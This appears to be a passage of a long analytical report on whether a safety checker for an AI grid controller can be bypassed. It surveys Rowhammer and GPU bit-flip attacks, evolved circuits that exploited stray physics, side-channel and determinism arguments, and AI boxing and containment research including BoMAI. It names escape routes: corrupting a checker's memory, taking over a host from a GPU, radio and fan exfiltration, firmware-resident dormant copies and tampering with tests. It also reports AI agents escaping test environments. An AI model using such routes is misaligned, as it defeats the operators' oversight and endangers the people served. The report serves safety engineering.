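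The checker can easily protect the approval bit by storing a 64-bit pattern for yes and the same pattern with every bit inverted for no. A single flip then produces neither pattern, and the driver sends the safe replacement. But this doesn't protect the checker's list of working lines, safety limits or instructions, which are also in memory. A flip in any of these could make the checker store a valid yes for an unsafe byte.

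### Memory with built-in protection

Seaborn and Dullien (2015) showed that attackers could use the flips. One of their programs gained the privileges of the operating system's kernel, and another escaped from Native Client, a sandbox for untrusted code.

Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, in which the memory chip tracks rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers soon found ways to bypass the defence on DDR4, the next generation of memory. The cells had also become easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites earlier tests in which the number of openings needed to disturb them fell from 139,000 in DDR3 to about 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in a low-power type of memory.

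DDR5 has better tracking and resisted the older attacks for longer. In September 2025, a team from ETH Zurich and Google announced an attack that defeats this tracking. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) reports bit flips on all 15 DDR5 modules tested. The attack took full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds.

All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, the largest manufacturer, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*. If they were a random sample, at least 82 percent of the company's modules are vulnerable, at 95 percent confidence. The result is no evidence about other manufacturers' memory, but the researchers warn against assuming that it is safe. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that they used only one type of computer, based on AMD's Zen 4 processors. The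 modules dated from 2021 to 2024. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that nobody can update memory already in use, so it will stay vulnerable for years.

### Flipping bits in an AI model

An AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are usually stored in a graphics card's own memory. Lin and colleagues were the first to flip bits there. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and turned off its error correction. They flipped eight bits while testing about one percent of the memory. They found no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop card or on an A100, a server card that uses HBM, a different type of memory.

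They then used single flips to damage five image-recognition models that a second user was running on the same card. One flip in one weight cut ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, from 80.26 to 0.08 percent. Random guessing would score 0.1 percent.

A single bit can do this because of how the computer stores a weight. These models used 16-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F. The value is

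± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024).

Changing the top bit of E from 0 to 1 adds 16 to E, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and dominates the rest of the calculation. Two of the four flips that Lin and colleagues tried changed this bit. The other two changed bits in F, which altered the weight by at most about 6 percent and had almost no effect on accuracy.

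The accuracy figures are the worst of 50 attempts for each flip and model, and each attempt hit a different weight. But with one of the damaging flips, the models had on average lost over 99 percent of their original accuracy after only eight attempts. The attack also needed a memory manager that let one user influence where the other user's data went.

If this happened to the grid controller, the checker could still block any unsafe bytes the damaged model sent. But a bit flip could ruin the checker too if it were a neural network.

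Eight flips are very few, but the number rose quickly. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the graphics-card attacks by flips per gigabyte, with error correction off. The 2025 attack comes to 16, and three later ones by various groups range from 18 to 758. Their own new attack, which they published in August 2026, produced between 73,000 and 378,000 on four NVIDIA workstation cards. (These are extrapolations, since they tested half a gigabyte or less of each card.)

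If the approval bit sits at a random place in graphics memory, the chance that it occupies a vulnerable cell is about 1 in 500 million with the 2025 attack on the A6000 and about 1 in 22,000 with the new attack on the A5000, the most vulnerable of the four cards. The cell must also flip in the right direction, so the chance of a wrongful approval is somewhat lower. An attacker who can influence where the checker's data is stored can raise that chance.

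### What error correction stops

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The usual scheme can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but if three are wrong it may "correct" the block to another wrong value. After the 2025 attack, NVIDIA urged customers to turn error correction on (The Hacker News, 2025). Lin and colleagues agreed that it stopped their attack, and measured a slowdown of 3 to 10 percent on AI workloads.

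This was good advice while flips were rare. If N flips land at random among K blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about

N² / 2K.

The 2025 attack produced eight flips among about 34 million 16-byte blocks, so the formula gives about one chance in a million of a pair. Because N is squared, ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many pairs. On the A5000, the new attack produced about 94,000 flips among 17 million blocks. The formula gives about 265 pairs for that card, and Lin and colleagues found 306, along with two triples.

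They then attacked an A6000 with error correction on and caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Within 18 hours, the card had reported itself as defective. When this card detects two wrong bits in a block, it stops every program and needs a reset. A grid checker running on it would stop too, so the operator must decide in advance what the plant does if the checker returns no result.

Error correction also failed to prevent a takeover. The card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop a program after detecting a double error, and the program can use the corrupted data in the meantime. An unprivileged program on the card gained full control of the host computer by exploiting either this delay or a triple error that the card miscorrected without noticing. Preparing the attack took four days, and running it took under two minutes. Lin and colleagues could turn on error correction only for the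 A6000, because they rented the other cards from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless reports that the attack worked on all four cards with error correction on.

This takeover is a problem for any plan to run the AI on a graphics card and the checker on the host's main processor. The checker's data would be in different memory chips, but the AI's program could take control of the host and then rewrite that data.

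NVIDIA has since changed its advice, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research. The version OSG passed on to its members is that error correction alone is not a complete defence, and that operators should also turn on the IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. This blocks the takeover that uses the 10-millisecond delay, as demonstrated on the A6000. But according to Lin and colleagues, the takeover that uses a silent triple error works even with the IOMMU on. They found only one such error on the card with correction enabled, so this route is much rarer.

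Counting corrected errors can warn of an attack. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) notes that an attacker who wants to get past error correction must first search for suitable cells, and the search causes errors the system can detect. But on the cards in the 2026 study, the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

The largest AI models mostly run on server cards with HBM, and neither Toronto study flipped a bit in HBM. This is only weak evidence that HBM is safe, because both teams used attacks developed for GDDR6, and newer types of HBM correct errors inside the chip, which can hide single flips. Tests on special equipment did flip bits in older HBM after about 20,000 openings.

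### Refreshing, counting and spacing

Refreshing memory more often gives an attacker less time between refreshes. SecurityWeek reports that tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix from flipping any bits on the test machines but reduced performance by 8.4 percent. This is a useful stopgap, but somebody may find an attack that works in the shorter time.

Marazzi and colleagues conclude that future memory must count how often each row opens. The chip can then request a refresh before any row reaches a dangerous number, whatever pattern the attacker uses. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* reports that the industry has approved a standard for this, called PRAC, but that DDR5 systems at the time did not support it. A proof could use such a count much more easily than target row refresh, because it would need only a limit on openings and evidence that no cell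 flips below that limit.

Operating systems can also leave empty guard rows around sensitive data. The guard rows take up memory, and *SLasH-DSA* (2025) points to attacks that flip bits by accessing rows further away.

Google considers memory encryption of no real value as a defence here unless the system also checks cryptographically that nobody has altered the data. Flipping a bit of encrypted data makes the decrypted block unpredictable, so on the grid, an approval bit in that block has about an even chance of being 1.

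### Giving the checker its own hardware

A Rowhammer flip reaches only nearby rows in the same chip, so physically separating the memory blocks this path whatever access pattern the attacker uses. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU, for example, gives each customer separate memory channels. Lin and colleagues say that this would have prevented them from tampering with another customer's model, though they did not test it. The partitions still share other hardware, as the counters on the GH200 showed.

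Suppose the grid operator puts the checker back on its own circuit board, with its own processor, memory and power supply. The only link from the controller's computer carries the byte, and the checker's board alone drives the wire to the plant. However many bits the controller flips in its own memory, it can affect the plant through the link only by changing the number it submits, and the checker's proof already covers all 256 numbers.

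Cosmic rays or ageing parts may still flip bits on the checker's separate board, but these flips don't depend on what the controller computes. An engineer can therefore estimate the failure rate by running copies of the board and counting errors, then add that rate to the proof's bound. This method wouldn't work if the checker and controller shared memory, because the failure rate would depend on which program the controller runs, and nobody can test every program.

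The link has to be simple for this to work. *Thunderhammer* (2025) describes how devices plugged into a computer's expansion slot or Thunderbolt port can flip bits in its main memory, which these connections let them access directly. If the operator connected the two boards this way, the controller might be able to hammer the checker's memory. A plain serial wire that delivers eight bits to a fixed register does not give the controller direct access to that memory.

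A separate power supply matters because software can cause errors in the processor as well as in memory. Some processors let privileged software lower their voltage to save energy, but they make mistakes if the voltage is too low. In the Plundervolt attack of 2019, researchers with administrator rights on Intel machines used this to make multiplications produce wrong results. A checker that shared a processor with the controller could therefore return the wrong verdict even if every bit in memory was correct.

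### Has an AI system ever done this?

People wrote the programs that caused the flips in all these experiments. None of the studies or the news reports about them describes an AI system that caused a memory or voltage fault unprompted. According to The Next Web, the Chinese model Kimi K3 and OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments in separate incidents in the summer of 2026, and neither escape needed a hardware flaw.

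It is also unlikely to happen by accident. A cache handles most repeated reads, so an ordinary program seldom opens the same row of memory thousands of times between refreshes.

An agent that can run its own programs on a graphics card could cause bit flips deliberately. The Toronto team plans to publish its attack code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web, so an agent would not have to invent the method. It would still need a vulnerable card. If error correction was on, it would probably also need several days of preparation, and an operator watching the error counts might notice during that time.

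## Must a system know about a hidden path to use it?

An AI system has to know about a bypass path to make plans that involve it, but it can use one without knowing. In two experiments on electronic circuits, automatic searches produced circuits that relied on physical effects the searches had no description of, because those circuits scored higher. But a program that correctly computes a fixed mathematical function can learn about its surroundings only from its inputs. If those contain no information about computers, it has no basis for planning to corrupt a memory chip.

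### An evolved circuit

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, configured a reconfigurable chip using an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection. The chip was a grid of small logic cells, and software could set what each cell computed and which neighbours it took signals from. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits fully specified their configuration.

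The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A designer would normally time the input with a clock or a capacitor, but this circuit had neither. Many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell responded within a few billionths of a second, while the tones took about 100,000 times as long to complete a cycle.

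The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. Strings with higher scores had more offspring in the next generation, with a few random changes. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, mostly because each test lasted five seconds.

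Thompson then forced cells to constant values to see which ones the circuit could do without. Only about half the cells had any chain of connections leading to the output, but some of the others turned out to be necessary. Fixing the result of one such cell severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used that result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The algorithm worked only with strings of bits and their scores, so it had no description of either effect.

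Later accounts make the circuit sound more fragile than it was. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. But Thompson reported that it worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, and made brief errors when he heated or cooled the chip further. When he moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent, but another circuit scored within 0.1 percent of perfect. A circuit can therefore depend on an undocumented physical effect and still pass tests under moderately different conditions.

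### An oscillator that turned into a radio

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, describe a search that went further and used signals from outside the circuit. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, at 25 kilohertz and without capacitors. The algorithm connected ten transistors through a board of electronic switches and measured the output 20 times over 2 milliseconds. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was

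a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards steadiness. Layzell included a because ten transistors almost never oscillate by chance, and the search needed something to reward at the start, even if it was only noise.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby PCs. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and those signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn high scores. The score depended only on the output signal, so a circuit could do well by receiving a signal instead of generating one.

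Other circuits in Layzell's experiments depended on the laboratory in different ways. One group stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, because the circuits were using it as an electrical path to ground. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

### Scoring on real hardware

In both experiments, the algorithm tested each circuit on real hardware. If a stray physical effect improved a circuit's output, the circuit scored higher and had more offspring. Thompson had earlier tried a score that recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, but those experiments failed. His later, finer measurement let the algorithm reward small, irregular voltage changes that a digital designer would ignore.

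A simulation would have excluded most of this. Bird and Layzell point out that a programmer has to specify in advance how each part of a simulated device responds to each stimulus. If the program contains no radio waves, no simulated circuit can evolve to pick them up. They also describe a simulation of the evolved oscillators that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

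Thompson's unconnected cells influenced other cells on the same chip, and the radio brought signals in, so neither experiment demonstrates an outward bypass path, the kind that matters for a safety proof. But selection can favour an outward path in the same way, provided that using it affects the score.

Suppose an engineer trains the grid controller on the live grid and scores it by how close the frequency stays to 50 hertz. The controller runs in the data centre whose load can swing by 100 megawatts. Some versions happen to compute less when the frequency is low, which relieves the grid and improves their scores. Training would favour these versions, even though nothing in the controller represents its own power consumption. If the engineer instead trains it in a simulation that receives only the byte, its load can't affect the score, so training can't select load patterns for their effect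 on the grid. The load still affects the real grid once the controller is in use, but any benefit or harm is accidental.

Simulations have their own flaws, and training can exploit those as well. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from machine learning, most of them told first-hand by the researchers involved. In one group, AI systems broke the intended constraints of their training environments and did things the developers had thought impossible. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. That may be true, but they chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often it happens.

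### Leaks in and leaks out

In the 2022 online post *Side-channels*, Dalrymple argues that leaks into a computation can be closed, unlike leaks out of it. An observer outside the computer can use any physical instrument, such as an accurate clock, a microphone or a magnetic sensor. Shielding and distance help, but Dalrymple doesn't expect them to stop every leak. An attacker inside the computation has no instruments because it is part of a mathematical function, and any machine that computes the function correctly gets the same answer, whatever the machine is made of and wherever it is.

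This can be written in terms of information. Let X be everything the computation receives, including the program itself, and let V be all the values it computes. Let E stand for the facts about its surroundings. If the machine makes no mistakes, V is a function of X, and it follows that

I(E; V) ≤ I(E; X),

where I(A; B) is the average number of bits that B reveals about A. The program can't extract more information about the world than it was given. If the inputs contain none, then V contains none either.

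Unlike C, V leaves out the timing of the computation, which depends on the surroundings. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training its largest language model of the time, describes speed variations of 1 to 2 percent over the course of a day because hotter midday weather affected the processors. A program with a good clock could in principle detect from this that its surroundings have a daily cycle. Without a clock, it computes the same values slightly earlier or later and cannot detect the difference.

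The inequality also does not apply to effects in the other direction. The machine draws current and gives off heat however little information the program has.

Dalrymple sets two conditions. First, the training data must be just as likely in a universe with very different physics, where the AI's builders are octopus minds made of organosilicon. Go games that a system plays against itself meet this condition. Randomly shaped objects in a simulation of Newtonian physics come fairly close and would be more useful for engineering, but Dalrymple considers them riskier. Second, the sandbox must not give the program a clock, a network, a source of randomness or any other way to get different results from the same inputs, and the machine must have error-correcting memory.

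Both conditions are necessary, because a program with no clock can learn virology from a textbook, and a program trained only on Go could learn about its hardware if it had a clock. Dalrymple doesn't think AI developers meet either condition by default. He suggests people in AI laboratories push for one of them, or both if they can.

### Can the program work out what it runs on?

One objection from commenters on the post is that correct arithmetic already reveals something about the machine. Computers round most fractions, so the order of additions can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If a machine adds up a long list by splitting it equally among eight processor cores, the rounding errors contain evidence of that split.

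Dalrymple replied that binary arithmetic with rounding is probably natural for any civilisation that builds computers, so it reveals little about ours. He agreed that some details, such as the spare bits in the code for "not a number", differ between manufacturers and should be filtered out. The commenter answered that each remaining choice, such as how many bits go to the exponent, still reveals a little, and that these small pieces of information add up.

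The commenter is right that the information isn't zero. Rounding rules are part of the function, so they belong to X, and engineers on Earth chose them. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices could pick out one design from about a million. But a program that has never encountered those designs can't match its 20 bits against them. It would have to work out from pure mathematics how real computers are built, and then find a flaw in one. That seems very unlikely, though it's hard to prove impossible for an arbitrarily capable system.

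Another objection is that when parallel processors add to the same total in whatever order they finish, the rounding depends on timing, and timing depends on the surroundings. Dalrymple's answer is to fix the order, so that some processors occasionally wait for others. He argued that graphics processors can do this with no noticeable loss of speed compared with the best practice of the time. As a precedent, he cited programs on blockchains, which must give identical results on every computer in the network.

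Meta's engineers have since run deterministic training on single servers to find faulty ones. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that they had to turn off optimisations to a central part of the model, force a standard software library to use deterministic methods, and stop it from choosing the fastest method automatically. This supports Dalrymple's claim that determinism is achievable, at least on one server. It also suggests that determinism slows training, because engineers had added those features for speed.

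With 100,000 GPUs, Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes, and if the whole system stopped for each one, it would spend only 44 percent of its time training. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80 percent by splitting the system into groups and letting the healthy groups continue when one fails. But the amount of data that contributes to each training step now depends on which machines have failed, so hardware failures affect the model's final weights. If the whole system stopped for every failure again, it would lose 45 percent of its useful training time. A narrow system that trains on far fewer processors would lose much less, since Meta lost only 3 to 5 percent at 32,000 GPUs.

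A program can give the same result twice without being cut off from its surroundings. Some tools record every clock reading and other unpredictable input during a run, then supply the same values when they repeat it. The repeat is identical, but the program still received real clock readings the first time. *Themis* (2026), a paper on testing file systems, contrasts such recorders with platforms that are deterministic by construction, which remove the unpredictable inputs altogether and so can't reproduce bugs that depend on real hardware timing. Removing those inputs is a drawback for a tester, but Dalrymple's argument requires it.

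### Could the program build its own clock?

A further objection is based on Spectre, a class of processor flaws that lets a program infer data it has no permission to read, usually by timing its own operations. Dalrymple replied that programs in a web browser do this using clocks, timers and memory shared between tasks. He was confident that such attacks would be "robustly impossible" for a program that had none of these.

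A commenter suggested that a program might be able to measure time by causing memory errors. In a Rowhammer attack, whether a bit flips depends on how fast the program accesses memory, so the program could insert an instruction between accesses and count how many accesses it took to flip a bit. More accesses, or no flip at all, would mean that the instruction was slow. The commenter claimed only that nobody had ruled out something similar, not that this exact attack would work.

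The objection is correct in principle, because a machine whose memory flips under certain access patterns is no longer computing the function correctly. Error correction helps, since a corrected flip doesn't change the program's data, but attacks on error-correcting graphics memory showed that it doesn't remove the problem entirely. To exploit these flips, though, a system trained only on Go would have to guess that memory can fail, or happen to cause flips during training and score higher as a result.

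### How often does the hardware make a mistake?

Some errors happen without any attack, and each one breaks the premise that the machine computes the function correctly. Dalrymple cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computer clusters. He estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. Multiplying these gives

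0.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 1,000,000 = 0.0002 faults at the low end, and

20 × 10⁻⁹ × 3,000,000 = 0.06 at the high end.

He concluded that a program inside such a run would probably get no information at all from memory errors. His estimate of the training time holds up. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) gives nearly 300 GPU-years for GPT-3, which is about 2.6 million hours. (If "device" in the government study means a single memory chip, as it often does in such studies, the expected number of faults has to be multiplied by the number of chips per processor.)

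Published failure counts from later training runs are much higher than Dalrymple's rates would predict. Llama 3 was trained for 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or at most about 21 million device-hours. His rates predict at most about 0.4 memory faults in that time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that GPU memory failures caused 17.2 percent of the run's 419 unexpected interruptions, or about 72, which is about 170 times that maximum.

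These failures did not necessarily give the program any information. If the system detects a fault, stops, and restarts from a saved copy, a deterministic program continues as if nothing had happened. The errors that matter here change a result without the hardware reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption.

Salpekar and colleagues report 678 interruptions in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, including 155 from GPU memory and 37 from numerical problems such as silent corruption. They also report a rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server had eight GPUs, the job ran for about 57 million GPU-hours, with one numerical problem every 1.5 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run of 1 to 3 million GPU-hours would have between 0.7 and 2 numerical problems, rather than 0.0002 to 0.06.

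In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers in a model with 2 trillion of them jumped by more than 10 million. An error like this could ruin a model, but it's hard to see how anyone could learn virology from it.

The average is also a little misleading, because Meta's engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven of about 4,000 servers. A run of GPT-3's size on 1,000 GPUs would use 125 servers, so at that rate about one run in five would include a bad one. Dalrymple's fault rate is too low, but he may still be right that a run of that size probably has no such errors. His conclusion would be wrong for the largest runs. These counts also include only the problems that somebody noticed.

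Dalrymple looked only at memory, but processors also make arithmetic errors. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that silent corruption can get past error-correcting codes. Error-correcting memory therefore does not guarantee that a machine computes its function correctly.

The errors are also less random than Dalrymple assumed. He described any bits that a program might get from memory faults as "about as random as they come". *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports a GPU fault that depended on the type of data in the calculation. It appeared so irregularly that engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. A program could learn something about its hardware from a fault of this kind, but it would still learn nothing about viruses or people, which was Dalrymple's main claim.

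A follow-up post by another writer, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, goes further, putting the probability of learning anything through side channels at zero. It argues that only random errors remain once a developer removes the clocks, networks and other unpredictable inputs, and that nobody can learn from pure randomness. The conclusion doesn't follow if some errors depend on the data or the hardware. Dalrymple was more careful and wrote that engineering is never absolutely free of faults.

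Better checks could bring real machines closer to his ideal. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a check for models that calculate with whole numbers. Whole-number arithmetic has no rounding, so the check can locate an error exactly, and the system can then repair it or repeat the calculation. With rounded numbers, a checker has to tolerate small differences, so it will either miss some errors or raise false alarms. Using whole numbers would also remove the rounding differences that can reveal how a machine divides its additions. A fault in the checker itself would still be possible.

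### Which systems could be kept ignorant?

Dalrymple limited his claim to task-specific systems. He was "prepared to bet the farm" that they couldn't learn any virology through side channels if the laboratory made a decent effort at determinism. This seems right for a system that learns Go from its own games, and probably for one that designs mechanical parts in a simplified physics simulation.

Dalrymple's argument doesn't apply to language models. He says large collections of web text fail his first condition. A model trained on the web has very likely read about Rowhammer and the channels that carry data out of isolated computers, so it doesn't need to discover them by experiment. If it also works as an agent that runs programs, it usually has a clock and often a network connection, so the second condition fails as well.

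The grid controller falls somewhere in between. Even a simulated grid contains a good deal of information about the world. Its 50-hertz frequency is a human convention, and its demand pattern reflects the length of the day and when people cook. Once in use, the controller also receives new measurements every hour. But not much of this information is about memory chips, so a controller trained this way would have little basis for planning to exploit them. An engineer who built the same controller from a general-purpose language model would lose this protection.

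Ignorance also covers only deliberate use. A bypass can happen by accident, because training has favoured it, or because the system planned it. The probability of any bypass is therefore at most the sum of three terms:

P(B) ≤ P(accident) + P(training) + P(plan).

Suppose these are 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0008 in a given hour, which gives the bound of one in a thousand used earlier. Keeping the system completely ignorant removes the last term and cuts the bound to 0.0002, which is still 200 times the one-in-a-million risk that the proof allows through the output. Training in a simulation can reduce the second term, while the first depends on the hardware and what is near it.

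Accidental effects can be large. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that during training, tens of thousands of GPUs may raise or lower their power use at the same time, for instance when they all wait for a copy of the model to be saved. This can change a data centre's consumption by tens of megawatts in an instant and strain the power grid. The model doesn't need to know about the grid for this to happen.

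## What does research on boxing and sandboxing show about enforcing the assumption?

An operator who can't keep an AI system ignorant of bypass paths can still try to close them, which researchers call boxing. Most who have proposed ways to do this expect a box to gain time or lower the risk, not to guarantee safety. There is also a theorem that a certain boxed AI would eventually have no use for power over the outside world, and a proof that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI. Both assume physical isolation, so neither can settle whether anyone can achieve it.

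### What the boxing proposals claim

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. Read strictly, this definition already includes the complete-mediation assumption, because a machine that also disturbs its power supply does more than answer questions. They analysed and criticised several methods of control, and found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach.

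In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) defined a version of the confinement problem for AI and proposed a protocol for a more secure box, partly by limiting how much the AI may say. In slides on AI containment, Babcock describes the strictest policy as asking only a small number of multiple-choice questions, so that the answers have no room for hidden messages or tricks. Ten questions with four options each carry 20 bits, which is enough to pick out one message from about a million but too little for the AI to make an argument.

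The limit applies only to the designated output channel. A computer that leaks data by radio at 100 bits a second, as Guri's desktop PCs did, can send 360,000 bits in an hour, 18,000 times as much as the ten answers. Yampolskiy considered such paths, including coded messages that an AI might send with its cooling fans. One remedy he proposed is a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose programs have no direct access to the real hardware. This stops a program from setting the fan speed directly, but the program can still speed up the fans by making the processor work harder.

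In *The AI containment problem*, an essay on IAI's philosophy website, he calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes his protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy then looked at the security tools that people already use. Their paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), starts with a difficulty in testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. A careful team will want to test such a system before using it, but the system might tamper with the tests.

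A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database for security flaws in the main sandboxing and virtualisation products. Every major product they checked had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They saw no reason to think that any of these products could withstand an intelligence greater than ours. The search is now old, but Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, fits the same pattern.

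They considered such flaws more pressing than the exotic attacks that futurists had imagined, such as triggering unknown physics in a processor or turning ordinary components into radios. Guri has sent radio signals from ordinary memory, and Staat and colleagues have received radio signals with ordinary circuit boards, so the radio attack is no longer speculative. That doesn't make it wrong to put such flaws first, because an attack can be possible and still be much harder than exploiting a software bug.

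Disconnecting the machine from the internet isn't enough to enforce the assumption, because an air gap doesn't protect the tests, the monitoring software or the hardware from tampering. For example, an AI might leave a dormant copy of itself in a device's firmware, the software built into the device. The copy would still be there if the operator later reconnected the machine or moved the device to another one. An air gap therefore closes the network path only while it lasts, but the assumption also covers what happens afterwards.

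Babcock and colleagues see containment as a way to test AI systems that have other safety properties, such as a willingness to let people correct them, and not as a long-term answer. They distinguish three degrees of containment. Light containment is for developers who will accept it only if it doesn't get in their way, and medium containment is for those willing to accept large but reasonable burdens. Heavy containment is for cases that require a provable guarantee, including proofs that rely on complete mediation.

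For a working container, they recommend combining several dissimilar mechanisms, so that a flaw in one doesn't compromise the whole system. Turchin (2021) makes a similar proposal, modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. He describes boxing as a low-quality solution, but thinks that, as an additional measure, it could stop some treacherous AI systems.

How much the layers help depends on whether they fail together. If three layers each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if all three run on the same kernel, and the AI has a 2% chance of finding a kernel flaw that defeats them all, the chance of total failure is at least 2%, which is 20 times as high. This is a good reason to insist on layers that work differently, such as a sandbox and a separate circuit board rather than two sandboxes.

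### An AI with no use for the outside world

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI that would gain nothing by influencing the world outside its box. The AI, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI shows text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The steps are grouped into episodes. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and its remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

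BoMAI chooses its text to maximise its reward for the current episode only. If it talked the operator into sabotaging the grid, the operator would first have to leave the room, which would end the episode. The sabotage therefore could not increase the reward BoMAI maximises. By contrast, an AI that maximises its reward over the long run could gain by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward.

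The room only delays the text's effects on the world, because the operator eventually walks out having read it. The argument therefore requires something weaker than complete mediation, which is that no path leads from BoMAI's text to the outside world and back to its reward within one episode. A neighbour who overhears the operator reading the text aloud gives BoMAI no reason to seek power unless the neighbour could change the reward before the door opens.

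BoMAI also has to learn from data that influencing the outside world won't increase its reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might learn either a model in which the reward is the number the operator enters or one in which the reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit the data perfectly. But under the memory-cell model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process, once outside the room, that leads someone to change the cell.

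They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode caused. To favour benign models, they penalise memory. While an episode is running, a model can use only ℓ cells of working memory, though it has unlimited memory between episodes. BoMAI gives the model an initial weight proportional to

βˡ, where l is the number of cells ℓ and β is between 0 and 1.

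A benign model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. A model that isn't benign has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory. With β = 0.1, five extra memory cells make a model 100,000 times less likely at the start, other things being equal. If the two models make the same predictions, more data won't change that ratio.

Cohen and colleagues can't prove that models which aren't benign need more memory, so they assume it. Specifically, they assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than μ, a perfectly accurate model of the environment. The proof then goes as follows:

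1. The model that BoMAI considers most probable eventually becomes accurate and stays accurate.
2. With a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0, this model eventually never uses more memory than μ.
3. By the assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would use more memory than μ. So from some episode onwards, BoMAI's model is always benign.

The theorem assumes that no information can leave the room while the door is closed and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Suppose the screen's cable gives off radio waves that reveal the text, and an accomplice outside reads them and alters the reward before the episode ends. The real reward then depends on outside events that BoMAI's text caused, so μ itself is not benign, except in contrived cases. This makes the memory assumption false, because it would require μ to use more memory than itself.

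The theorem also describes only what happens eventually. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory (2021)*, a later paper on the same agent, offers only informal arguments about the period before that. BoMAI cannot be built as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. The support for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at better-than-average agents on the leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks, and found that those for larger environments used more memory. They present this as a sign that the assumption can be tested, not as proof of it.

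Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that BoMAI has no reason to plan to interfere with the outside world. It doesn't rule out accidental effects, such as swings in power use that disturb the electrical grid.

### Building the room

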